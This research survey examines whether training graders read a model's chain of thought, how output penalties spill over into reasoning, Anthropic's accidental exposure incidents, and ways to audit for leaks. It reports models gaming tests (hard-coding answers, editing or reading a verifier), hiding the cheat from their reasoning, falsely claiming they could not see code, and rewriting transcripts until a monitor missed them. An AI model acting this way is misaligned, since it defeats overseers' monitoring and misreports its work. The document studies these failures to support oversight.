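Training reinforces the unstated hack more than 1.5 times as strongly as the stated one, even though the rubric doesn't mention hacks or admitting to them. This situation is unlikely to arise in visual reasoning, which *Genesis* covers, but it is a risk if such a rubric is used for coding tasks. The risk would be smaller if the judge also compared the reasoning with the output, because it could then penalise the unstated hack for the mismatch between them.

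*MIThinker* (2026) describes a model that writes the thoughts behind a counsellor's replies in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. No answer key exists for each turn of such a conversation. The developers therefore add up a reward for the expected structure of the thought, a reward for appropriate behaviour, and a reward for how reasonable the thought is:

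```
R_reason = σ(f(T))
```

Here T is the text of the thought, f is a reward model trained on people's preferences about reasoning, and σ maps its score to the range from 0 to 1. This is the clearest case of direct pressure, because the last reward depends only on the reasoning text. A thought such as "she is resisting, so I'll steer her towards agreeing" might score lower than a bland one, even though it reveals exactly what the next reply is meant to do.

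Baker and colleagues put a misbehaviour monitor in the reward. A grader that checks for logical soundness has a different target, and it may improve reasoning that the model needs for its answer.

Some process rewards score actions rather than reasoning. In one part of GLM-4.5's training, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the next function call matches the annotated call in every field, including its name and parameters, and 0 otherwise. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model for agent tasks, describes rubrics that score each turn for the accuracy of its tool calls and how much new information it adds. A grader could score both from the calls and their results, without reading the reasoning. The report calls these "process-level rewards", a phrase other papers use for grading the reasoning.

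### Agents

A chat model usually writes one stretch of reasoning and one answer. An agent alternates between the two, so its episode has the form

```
x, z_1, a_1, e_1, z_2, a_2, e_2, …, z_T, a_T, e_T, y
```

where x is the task, z_t is the reasoning before action t, a_t is the action, e_t is the reply from the tool or user, and y is the final message. A grader may receive only y, or the final state of the files, or all the actions and replies, or everything.

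*GLM-4.5* is fairly precise about several of these cases. For web search, the accuracy of the final answer is the reward for the whole episode. For coding, the training tasks come with tests that can be run. A malformed tool call ends the episode with a reward of zero. For tasks with many function calls, the reward is 1 only if every call has the correct format and the following condition holds, with the report's symbols changed to match those above:

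```
TaskCompleted(x, e_0, a_1, e_1, …, a_T, e_T)
```

Either rules or a language model judge decides whether the task is complete. The formula doesn't include the reasoning z_t, so taken literally, it means the judge never sees the reasoning. But the formula may simplify the judge's real input. Some of these tasks require the model to talk to a simulated user, and the formula has no separate term for the model's messages to that user either, though the judge would probably need them.

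Even a judge that sees only actions may read some of the model's plans. Suppose a coding agent writes in its reasoning that the tests use only three inputs, so the function could return three fixed values. It then edits the function, adds the comment "hard-coded for the known cases", and sends the message "All tests now pass". The comment also contains the plan, and software that removes the reasoning leaves the comment in place because it is part of a tool call.

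Under the definition used so far, the comment is output, so grading it doesn't put pressure on the chain of thought. But if a code-quality grader penalises the comment, the agent can delete it and keep the three fixed values, and an overseer loses information. The same applies to commit messages, to-do files and notes to other agents, which may contain working that a chat model would write in its reasoning section. When a developer reports that graders saw "only actions", a reader also needs to know how much of its planning the agent does in those actions.

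Recent agents also make the boundary harder to draw. GLM-5 can think before every tool call, which is called interleaved thinking. In coding tasks it also keeps all its earlier reasoning in context across turns, which is called preserved thinking, so it doesn't have to repeat that work. A developer grading turn 30 might remove that turn's reasoning but give the grader the earlier conversation as background. If that conversation includes preserved thinking, the grader receives the reasoning from the previous 29 turns.

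*GLM-5* describes training software that converts episodes from all agent tasks into a shared format, a list of messages, while each task runs its own reward code as a separate service. The shared format makes it easy to pass the whole list to a grader, but each service could handle the reasoning differently. One model may therefore have had its reasoning graded on search tasks and hidden from the grader on coding tasks, and readers couldn't tell this from a single sentence about "the reward model" in a technical report.

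### What published recipes disclose

Two other open-weight models from 2025 ended their training with learned graders, but it is unclear whether those graders could read the reasoning. Nvidia's Llama Nemotron went through preference training for chat after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 learned from AI feedback after reasoning training, which penalised length so strongly that the model's reasoning rarely exceeds a paragraph.

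The table brings together the published recipes, mostly for models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Stage | What the grader reads | Stated or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Helpfulness | Output only | Stated |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Harmlessness | Reasoning and output | Stated |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | General tasks | Probably reasoning and output | Unstated; inferred from the discussion of length |
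| Qwen3 (2025) | General tasks and preferences | The "response" | Unstated whether this includes reasoning |
| Llama Nemotron (2025) | Preferences | Unknown | Unstated |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | AI feedback | Unknown | Unstated |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Preferences and instruction following | "Responses" | Unstated whether this includes reasoning |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Search and coding agents | Final answer or test results; format of tool calls | Stated |
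| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Multi-turn function calling | Function calls and replies | Stated in a formula, which may be simplified |
| GLM-5 (2026) | General tasks | Unknown | Unstated |
| AgentOmnia (2026) | Agent tasks | The "trajectory" | Unstated whether this includes reasoning |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | Agent tasks | Actions in each turn | Unstated whether it also reads reasoning |
| Genesis (2026) | Visual reasoning | Reasoning steps and answer | Stated |
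| MIThinker (2026) | Counselling | The thought text, among other things | Stated |

The two recipes from 2026 that clearly state what the grader reads are for specialised systems that deliberately reward reasoning. That year's reports on broader models describe their graders in some detail, including their biases and compute requirements, but don't specify whether the graders read the reasoning.

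If a developer doesn't say whether its graders could read the reasoning, that is weak evidence that they could. DeepSeek and OpenAI deliberately hid the reasoning from some graders and explained why, and other developers who did the same would probably have mentioned it. However, software for running reasoning models often returns the reasoning in a separate field, so a developer could leave it out of the grader's input without deciding to. For a model marked "unstated" in the table, an overseer should treat direct pressure on the reasoning as a real possibility, especially if the graders also scored safety.

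## Pressure on the reasoning when only the answer is graded

To protect the reasoning, DeepSeek's team hid it from the helpfulness grader, and OpenAI hid it from the judge in deliberative alignment. This prevents direct pressure, but training on the output may still change the reasoning, because the same weights write both and the model reads its reasoning as it writes the output. This effect is known as spillover. Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning between training runs, by reading it and then changing the training tasks.

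### How an output reward reaches the reasoning

Suppose the model that repairs programs must also send the user a closing message. A grader reads only this message and lowers the reward if it admits that the model edited the tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make such admissions less likely in the message, but nothing limits the effect to the message. If the model learns to avoid the subject in general, it may also avoid it in its reasoning.

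Spillover through shared weights can happen without the model learning a general habit. The last layer of a transformer has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which helps determine how probable that token is at any position. If training makes a word less probable in the answer by changing those weights, the word also becomes rarer in the reasoning.

A habit presumably carries over from the answer to the reasoning more readily when the model has learned only a weak distinction between the two. *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post on how reasoning models work, describes where reasoning tokens go as a learned convention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, for example, learned in training to emit the tokens that switch to a separate channel for analysis.

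The other route is conditioning, which would operate even if different weights wrote the reasoning and the output. A message that follows reasoning about editing the tests is more likely to mention the edit. Suppose every attempt edits the tests and earns 1 for passing them, and an admission in the message costs 0.5. After reasoning that states the plan, the message admits the edit 80% of the time. After reasoning that doesn't, it does so 10% of the time. The average rewards are

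```
plan stated in the reasoning:   1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60
plan left out:                  1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95
```

Leaving the plan out of the reasoning therefore earns 0.35 more on average, although the grader never reads the reasoning. A developer who swapped the reasoning and scored the same message again would find no difference, because the pressure comes from which messages tend to follow which reasoning. Its size is

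```
penalty × [ P(admission | plan stated) − P(admission | plan left out) ]
```

This pressure falls to zero if the model can state a plan in its reasoning and reliably leave it out of the message. Training can teach the model to do that, so the result depends partly on what it learns first. If it soon learns to leave such plans out of the message, its reasoning may stay candid. If it first learns to avoid the subject in both places, the pressure eventually disappears, but the reasoning can still avoid the subject because nothing rewards the model for becoming candid again.

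### Experiments with penalties on the output

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note from the MATS programme, tested whether spillover happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles from Reasoning Gym using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward combined a term for solving the puzzle with a penalty that depended only on the output.

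In the single-turn setting, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned which of them activated a detector. It then had to say whether a new object would activate it and briefly explain its answer. The researchers penalised each use of the word "detector" in the output, up to a maximum. The word also became much rarer in the reasoning, where its frequency fell to zero in some runs.

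In the multi-turn setting, which was closer to the case that worries overseers, the model had to find the size of the largest island of ones in a grid of zeros and ones. It had a terminal and a file, verifier.py, that checked its answer against a stored value called GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers added a random nonzero number to the stored value, so an honest solution always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored value or change the file so that it accepted any answer.

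In one set of runs, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning, but the model kept reading the stored value and passed as often as before. The researchers regard this as obfuscation. It would defeat a monitor that searched for the phrase, but the model typically wrote "answer" instead, and a human reader could probably still have followed what it was doing.

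When the penalty targets a single word or phrase, a change to the last layer could explain the whole result. The researchers therefore ran another set of experiments with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, so that the model couldn't avoid the penalty by changing a single word. The judge was shown the model's explanation of each command, but not the command or the reasoning. The penalty rose with the judge's confidence that the model was reading the verifier's code.

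The reasoning still changed. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its reasoning that it had read the verifier. Later, it attempted the puzzle again in its reasoning without mentioning the file. The researchers also applied the same judge to the reasoning, purely as a measurement, and the penalty score fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, according to a commenter on the note. In most attempts, the model claimed in its output that it couldn't see the code, even though it read it in the same turn. It made no such claims in runs without the penalty.

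The pass rate was 82.6% with the judge's penalty and 93.8% without it. The commenter suggests that rewards of this kind may be uncompetitive, or that the penalty may have reduced the bad behaviour itself. A longer run makes both interpretations less likely. After 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, the score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, while the pass rate was 87%. Since no honest solution could pass, the model was still cheating in most episodes. The score may have fallen partly because the model switched from reading the file to overwriting it, but the false claims in the output show that concealment was common.

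It is less clear how much these results imply for a frontier model. The cheat took almost no reasoning, there was only one task in the multi-turn setting, and honest work never earned the task reward. The judge also came close to grading the reasoning, because its input was a running explanation of what the model was doing. On the other hand, the researchers didn't have to search for the effect. The two word penalties were the first they tried, and they adjusted the judge's prompt only until the penalty on the output behaved reasonably.

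The model's size may matter more. A commenter on the research note expects less spillover in models that distinguish more strongly between reasoning and response, and suspects that Qwen3-4B hardly distinguishes them. He proposes repeating the experiment with models of several sizes, and telling the model that it may be penalised for an admission in the output but not in the reasoning. If spillover shrank with size or with that instruction, an output-only grader would be less concerning for large models.

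The experiments also tested only remarks that the model could drop without doing worse on the task. Another commenter suggests a puzzle in which the model must track several detectors. One might respond to warm colours, one to soft objects and one to round objects, while a final detector activates only when the warm-colour detector and at least one of the other two are active. A 4-billion-parameter model probably couldn't solve this without writing out the intermediate results. If those steps stayed readable under an output penalty, that would support the view that spillover mainly removes optional remarks. If the model replaced them with a private code, that would mean spillover can make necessary reasoning unreadable too.

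### Separating the models or the rewards

One remedy, proposed by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the output. The researchers call these models the mind and the face. The face reads the mind's reasoning before writing the output. Any habits the face learns from output graders stay in its own weights.

The researchers tried a simple version on the detector puzzle, training both models at the same time. The mind sometimes kept using the word "detector" in its reasoning, but results varied widely between runs, and the researchers describe them only as some positive evidence. This setup blocks spillover through shared weights but not through conditioning. The mind still receives the full reward, including the penalty, so it can get a higher reward by avoiding words that the face might repeat. One of the researchers therefore takes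 the remaining spillover as some evidence that conditioning contributed.

Using two models also takes more memory and compute. Both sets of weights have to stay in memory, and the face has to process all the text before it can start writing because it can't reuse the mind's intermediate calculations. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual compute, since a developer could always run both models on every token. In the multi-turn setting with the judge, their unoptimised runs took 30% longer with two models of the same size. A smaller face should reduce the overhead, since presenting a conclusion is easier than reaching it.

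The other remedy, which one of the researchers proposed in the comments, keeps the penalty away from the reasoning tokens. In ordinary training, the task reward r_task and the output penalty r_pen (a negative number) both multiply the gradients of the reasoning z and the output o. The proposed update removes the penalty from the term for the reasoning:

```
ordinary:   (r_task + r_pen) · ∇log π(z | x)  +  (r_task + r_pen) · ∇log π(o | x, z)
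separated:   r_task          · ∇log π(z | x)  +  (r_task + r_pen) · ∇log π(o | x, z)
```

In the example with the closing message, both kinds of reasoning now receive a reward of 1, so the advantage of 0.35 disappears. The change needs almost no extra computation. But if one model writes both the reasoning and the output, the penalty still alters the shared weights through the output term. Each remedy blocks only one route, so a developer has to combine them to block both.

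| Training setup | Shared weights | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one combined reward | Open | Open |
| Mind and face, one combined reward | Blocked | Open |
| One model, separated rewards | Open | Blocked |
| Mind and face, separated rewards | Blocked | Blocked |

Running all four setups on the same task would show how much each route contributes. The research note covers only the first two, so it has no measurements for separated rewards. The researchers promised to examine other interventions in later work, and a follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, appeared in November 2025.

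A developer who adds a distinct penalty to a task reward can easily separate the two. Under GRPO, the developer also has to normalise them separately, because otherwise the penalty affects the average and standard deviation that determine the advantage of every reasoning token. Preference training usually provides only a combined score. A reward model's score of 0.7, for example, may reflect both sound content and pleasant wording, in unknown proportions. If the developer withholds the whole score from the reasoning, the reasoning gets no training signal on that task.

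Separating the rewards has a further drawback when the output reward is meant to improve the model's reasoning. A safety grader that penalises harmful replies would normally reinforce reasoning that leads to better decisions about when to refuse. Separated rewards remove this reinforcement along with the incentive to conceal. The method therefore suits rewards for tone and presentation better than rewards for judgement.

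### Changing the tasks after reading the reasoning

A developer can keep the reasoning out of every reward and still select on it. OpenAI's researchers did this when they repaired training tasks after a model's reasoning revealed flaws in them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) warns more generally that selecting against observed reward hacking may push a model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to escape detection.

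Suppose a model exploits flaws in 20 training tasks. It states the exploit in its reasoning on 12 of them but not on the other 8. The developer finds and repairs the 12. In the next run, cheating can earn a reward only on the remaining 8 tasks, where this kind of model tends to leave the exploit out of its reasoning. There is less cheating overall, but reinforcement learning now reinforces only the cheating that the model doesn't mention.

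Choosing between finished runs can have the same effect. Suppose model A cheats in 10% of episodes and its reasoning mentions the cheating in half of those, so a monitor that reads the reasoning flags 5% of episodes. Model B cheats in 12% and its reasoning mentions the cheating in a quarter of those, so the monitor flags 3%. A developer who releases the model with fewer flags picks B, even though it cheats more often and its reasoning is less likely to mention it. A developer who keeps revising the cold-start examples until the flags stop runs the same risk.

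Selecting among runs exerts much weaker pressure than a reward does. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the developer's preference, whereas reinforcement learning scores every episode. Selection should do little damage unless a developer repeats it many times or the runs' chains of thought differ greatly in candour.

A developer can reduce the damage by using the reasoning only to discover a type of flaw, and then removing that flaw everywhere. For example, if one trace shows that the model can edit the tests, the developer can make the test files read-only in every task. This prevents the edits whether or not the model mentions them in its reasoning. Deleting only the task that produced the trace would leave the flaw in tasks where the model edits the tests without mentioning it.

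### Whether spillover has shaped Claude's reasoning

In an appendix to the same Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training that, in effect, optimised against the chain of thought, but he doesn't think Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to graders is the main cause.

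He mainly suspects spillover from the output to the thinking field. He thinks that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the two, and that they sometimes do their thinking in the output. When a model works through a problem in its reply, an ordinary output grader scores that working. If the model treats the thinking field as more of the same kind of text, the style that earns high scores in the reply will appear there too.

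Greenblatt presents this as a guess, and the appendix supports it with an observation about how the models behave, not an experiment. He also thinks it plausible that the cold-start data contains examples where a model clearly does some reasoning without writing it down, and that this habit transfers broadly. Either explanation would account for missing remarks, so the omissions alone can't show which is right. Either way, he expects the main effect to be on what a model tends to write, rather than on its ability to reason without writing.

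The comparison with OpenAI gives the conjecture some support. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to describe an intent to misbehave in their reasoning. Developers of chat models normally train them with output graders. If OpenAI did so with these models, then such graders don't always stop a model from describing that intent, and a stronger separation between reasoning and output could explain the difference. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, including their starting data.

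A reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports from Anthropic's system card that accidental exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The reduction made no significant difference to how often the model evaded notice in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, or to the results of a set of monitorability tests. This fits Greenblatt's view that exposure wasn't the main cause, although habits copied from earlier models would explain the result equally well. According to the same comment, Opus 4.8's reasoning was also the least controllable of any Anthropic model in some time. That is a good sign for monitoring, so Opus 4.8 may have improved in a way the other tests didn't detect.

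Greenblatt seems to have extended the conjecture since. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* (2026), an essay about whether models are drifting away from human language, quotes a guess that appears to be his. The guess is that spillover has been a problem in all of Anthropic's models, and was at least as important a factor as Anthropic's deliberate training on reasoning before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. New models would also inherit some of the effect from their predecessors' reasoning traces. If the guess is right, Anthropic has never released a reasoning model whose chain of thought was effectively free of training pressure.

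The commenter treats the neat, readable English in Claude's reasoning as a sign of that pressure. Another participant replies that models from many developers reason in readable English and that OpenAI's o3 is the exception. He thinks starting with readable reasoning may be enough to keep it readable during reinforcement learning. He also asks what evidence could count against the pressure theory if its supporters can attribute any model's readable reasoning to training that outsiders haven't seen. This is a good objection to inferring pressure from readability. It is weaker against Greenblatt's original claim, which is about what the models leave out, because a readable chain of thought can still omit a motive.

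Outside researchers could test part of the conjecture by repeating the research note's experiments on open models that separate reasoning and output to different degrees. If the conjecture is right, models with weaker separation should show more spillover. Researchers could also vary how much a Claude model can think before it replies, and check whether its reasoning steps move into the reply when the thinking field is short or absent. That would confirm that the model uses the thinking field and the reply interchangeably, but not that output training had changed its reasoning.

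Only Anthropic can run the more direct tests. It could compare checkpoints from before and after a stage in which graders saw only the output, and count how often each mentions a hint or an intention that affected its behaviour. To test the cold-start explanation, it could train two copies with the same graders, one initially trained on earlier models' traces and the other on traces in which the model mentions such influences. If both copies came to omit such influences equally often during reinforcement learning, spillover would be the better explanation. If only the copy trained on earlier models' traces omitted them, and did so from the start, the omissions would more likely come from the data.

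## Checking whether graders saw the reasoning

A developer that decides to hide the reasoning from its graders can still expose it by mistake, because every piece of software that computes a reward has to hide it. Anthropic has disclosed such failures in several Claude models, and OpenAI has found that graders saw the reasoning in some of its past training. Anyone judging a model therefore needs to know the developer's policy and how the developer checked that training followed it.

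### What developers commit to

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI calls the guidelines best practices that reflect what it has learned so far, and expects to revise them.

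As reported, the rule covers automated graders in reinforcement learning. It doesn't clearly cover filters that select fine-tuning examples by their reasoning, or people who see the reasoning while they rate responses. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. A grader that can't read the reasoning has to recognise exploits from the model's actions, and its penalties can still affect the reasoning.

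OpenAI has a strong incentive to enforce the rule because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. It also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These evaluations may reveal that a model's reasoning has become less informative, but they can't show whether a grader caused the change.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, sets out a policy of not training against any monitoring that uses the chain of thought or the model's activations. Anthropic lists two exceptions for this model. The first was an error in the reward code. The second was the use of filters that could read the reasoning in some fine-tuning data, which was based on earlier models' transcripts. Depending on what they remove, such filters can favour misbehaviour that the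 reasoning doesn't mention over misbehaviour that it does.

Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview inherited some influence from earlier models. Early in training, it learned from their transcripts, and they had learned from still earlier models, going back to ones that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Redwood Research raised the same concern about OpenAI's models, and Anthropic confirms that its own models can be influenced in this way.

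Anthropic's trust in its training monitor, which looks for misbehaviour in reinforcement learning episodes, depends partly on this policy. To test the monitor, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught. With one attempt per transcript, the monitor caught the hacks less often, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks no longer did. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. That argument would be much weaker if a reward elsewhere in training penalised the same evidence in the reasoning.

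The paper by Korbak and colleagues, which some Google DeepMind researchers signed as individuals, recommends that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A company could follow that recommendation and still decide to let its graders see the reasoning.

### The incidents at Anthropic

Redwood Research counts three incidents at Anthropic. In one, the signal used to oversee Claude Opus 4 during training was produced with access to the model's reasoning. This seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether to prioritise keeping the reasoning out of training. An automated test would not have helped, because nobody had clearly stated a requirement for it to enforce.

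A technical error let graders see Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of training samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed the error and disclosed it in the model's system card, the document that describes its training and safety tests. A much larger error affected the same model, and Anthropic took longer to notice it.

Anthropic disclosed the larger error in the update on Mythos Preview. The company had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. These came from environments for computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

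Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the model became better at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, the model succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so the increase may be unrelated to the graders.

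A reader of the Redwood Research post reports 7.8% exposure for Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that Anthropic left a known error in place, because some of the model's training may have happened before the company found it. The share was much lower for Opus 4.8, but that doesn't establish that later models had none, so an overseer should look for the corresponding figure in each later model's system card.

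Redwood Research concludes that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. It argues that after the small error in Opus 4.6, the company should have changed its development process to prevent further exposure. It guesses that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process for catching faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

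Redwood Research describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation, so these estimates are rough. It also concedes that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't rely much on being able to monitor the reasoning, so it doesn't treat the incidents as representative of how carefully Anthropic carries out the central parts of its safety plan. An equally large error at OpenAI would damage OpenAI's safety argument more than these incidents damage Anthropic's.

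Redwood Research also expects such errors to become more common as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which currently try mainly to do well on whatever training might check. A leak of reasoning into a grader doesn't crash the training code or lower the model's scores, so an AI system writing that code has little reason to look for one.

### Whether exposure became pressure

The 8% figure measures exposure. One reader of the Redwood Research post argues that this exposure did not lead to training against the reasoning, because a grader can verify the results of tasks in these three areas without using the reasoning.

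Another reader replies that the graders may well have used the reasoning. A developer could easily include parts of its behaviour specification in a reward model's marking scheme, and the reward model would then penalise a stated intention to misbehave. Even a reward model meant to grade only task completion might mark down an attempt whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

Anthropic's account gives the reply some support. The reward code that received the reasoning included preference models "in some cases", and Anthropic accepts that this would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought. Those cases could be a small part of the 8%, so the share of episodes in which the reasoning affected the reward could be anywhere from close to zero to 8%. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how many of the affected episodes used a learned grader.

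A reader of the same post on Redwood Research's site wonders whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between software tasks and the three affected areas. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same instruction about its reasoning in each area. A difference would be some evidence that the graders had an effect, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect, since a habit learned on office tasks can carry over to software.

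### Reading the grader's inputs

The simplest check is to read exactly what each grader received. A configuration file shows only what its author intended, while the recorded input shows whether the software did it. The check has four steps:

1. List every program and model whose score affects training, including judges used only when another check fails and filters for fine-tuning data.
2. Record each grader's complete input at the last moment before it produces a score. For a language model, this is the whole prompt after the software has filled in the template.
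3. Look for reasoning from the current turn, reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation history, and summaries of either.
4. Note how much of training each affected grader covers, and when.

Reading every input is impossible in a large run, so an auditor has to take a sample. If a share p of the inputs contains reasoning, the probability that n random inputs all miss the fault is

```
P(miss) = (1 − p)^n
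```

For the 8% error and 100 inputs, this is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected input, the auditor needs

```
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

| Share of inputs with reasoning | Chance that 100 inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

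Redwood Research reaches the same conclusion without the formula. It thinks that checking 100 random inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, but that the small error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to catch by sampling. That error affected under 0.01% of samples, so catching it reliably would require checking at least 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises reasoning in a grader's input as a fault, a condition Redwood Research states for its estimate. If the auditor notices only half of the affected inputs, p falls from 8% to 4%, and the chance of missing the error with 100 inputs rises to only 1.7%. An auditor who hasn't been told that graders shouldn't see reasoning might object to only one affected input in a hundred, and the chance of missing the error would then be 92%.

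A clean sample also can't rule out exposure in the rest of the run. If 100 randomly chosen grader inputs contain no reasoning, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of all the inputs do. In a run of ten million episodes, the grader could still have seen the reasoning in almost 300,000.

An auditor can check far fewer inputs by choosing where to look. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all inputs, but all of the affected inputs fall in the last 1% of training. The fault then affects 1% of the inputs in that last part, so checking 299 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one affected input as checking 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the audit on influential parts of training, such as the end.

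Sampling grader inputs by environment also helps, because a coding mistake in one environment often exposes the reasoning to the grader in every episode from it. If a run uses 2,000 environments, reading one input from each finds every such mistake, even in environments that rarely appear in training. Finding a mistake that occurs only in unusual episodes, such as those where the closing marker of the reasoning is missing, requires reading more than one input per environment.

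Software can also search all the inputs, rather than a sample, for passages copied from the reasoning. This catches word-for-word exposure but raises false alarms, because a model often drafts a line of code in its reasoning and then repeats it in its output. It also misses summaries that use different words.

A developer may also lack a representative sample of grader inputs to read until it has trained a production model with a new set of environments. Redwood Research points out that an audit could at least have found the error after it affected one model and before training began on the next, so an audit of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview's training.

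### Changing only the reasoning

Reading inputs detects exposure. To find out whether exposure puts pressure on the reasoning, a developer can take a finished episode, replace the reasoning z with different reasoning z′, leave the prompt x and the output o as they are, and score the episode again:

```
Δ = R(x, z′, o) − R(x, z, o)
```

Redwood Research proposes running this test at scale on random episodes. If the grader is a deterministic program, any difference in score proves that the grade depends on the reasoning. In an agent's episode, the tester has to replace the reasoning before each action without changing the actions or the tool outputs, because a grader may legitimately score those.

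A language model grader may give different scores to the same text, so the tester first has to measure the noise by scoring unchanged episodes repeatedly. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the average difference over n episodes has a standard error of 0.14/√n. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.014, so an average shift of 0.03 would be detectable. Detecting a shift of 0.001 at two standard errors would take about 80,000 episodes.

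The replacement text can matter more than the number of episodes tested. Suppose a grader subtracts 0.5 from the score whenever the reasoning admits to changing the tests, and one episode in a thousand contains such an admission. If the tester randomly swaps reasoning between episodes, very few swaps add or remove an admission, and their effects cancel out on average. If the tester instead inserts "I'll change the tests instead" into the reasoning of every test episode, the score drops by 0.5 each time, and a handful of episodes is enough to reveal the penalty.

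A thorough test would therefore use several kinds of replacement, including an admission of cheating, a remark about pleasing the user, a doubt about the answer, and untidy but harmless reasoning. It would also report the results for each kind separately, because a grader that rewards confidence and penalises admissions could show an average change close to zero across all the kinds.

A related method compares two versions of a grader, one that receives the reasoning and one that doesn't. In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research recommends averaging the difference between their scores over several grading prompts, then dividing by how much the reward varies during training:

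```
effect of access = average difference between the two graders / standard deviation of the reward
```

If access to the reasoning changes the score by 0.004 on average and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.4, the ratio is 0.01. Unlike a raw difference in scores, this ratio expresses the pressure relative to everything else that affects the reward.

Noise limits this comparison too. Redwood Research considers it plausible that two graders without access to the reasoning would disagree in 3% of cases just because their prompts differ slightly. With that much background disagreement, the test can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes 1% of scores. Even a small effect could be harmful, because a large run applies it many times and GRPO's normalisation can magnify it.

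This is a good reason to prevent exposure rather than measure its effect afterwards. If the reasoning never reaches the grader, the developer doesn't have to estimate how much it affected the grades.

### Testing before each run

One commenter on the Redwood Research post calls this kind of error a solved problem in software development. Engineers routinely write integration tests, which run a whole chain of programs on a fixed example and block a release if the result is wrong. The commenter suspects that nobody wrote or enforced such a test for the reasoning because Anthropic's infrastructure and safety teams weren't talking to each other. This explanation is a guess, but the test is easy to specify.

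For each environment, the developer prepares two episodes with the same prompt and output but different reasoning, and plants a random string such as "k7QvX2" in the reasoning of one. The test runs both through the real reward code and captures the grader's inputs. If the two inputs differ anywhere, or if the random string appears, training doesn't start. Because the test compares inputs and not scores, noise in the grader's scores doesn't affect it. Every environment is tested equally, however many episodes it contributes, so finding a rare fault doesn't depend on sampling an episode that contains it.

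The test's reliability depends on its example episodes, which should include multi-turn conversations with earlier reasoning in the history, attempts that stop mid-reasoning, malformed markers, and cases where a fallback judge takes over. If a developer summarises the reasoning for a grader, the summary may omit the random string, but the comparison will usually still show that the inputs differ.

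Anthropic checks its environments for reward hacks and for inconsistencies between prompts and rewards before training. These checks found many problems, but they did not catch every faulty environment in time, and Anthropic hasn't quantified how well they work. A test for whether graders can see the reasoning could run at the same point. It would be much easier to get right than a search for reward hacks, because a program can compare two inputs without judging behaviour.

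The developer can also check the leak test by planting a leak in a copy of an environment. Anthropic tested its training monitor this way, using a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to have raised a severe issue. A leak test should find every planted leak, and any miss would show the developer which kind of episode to add.

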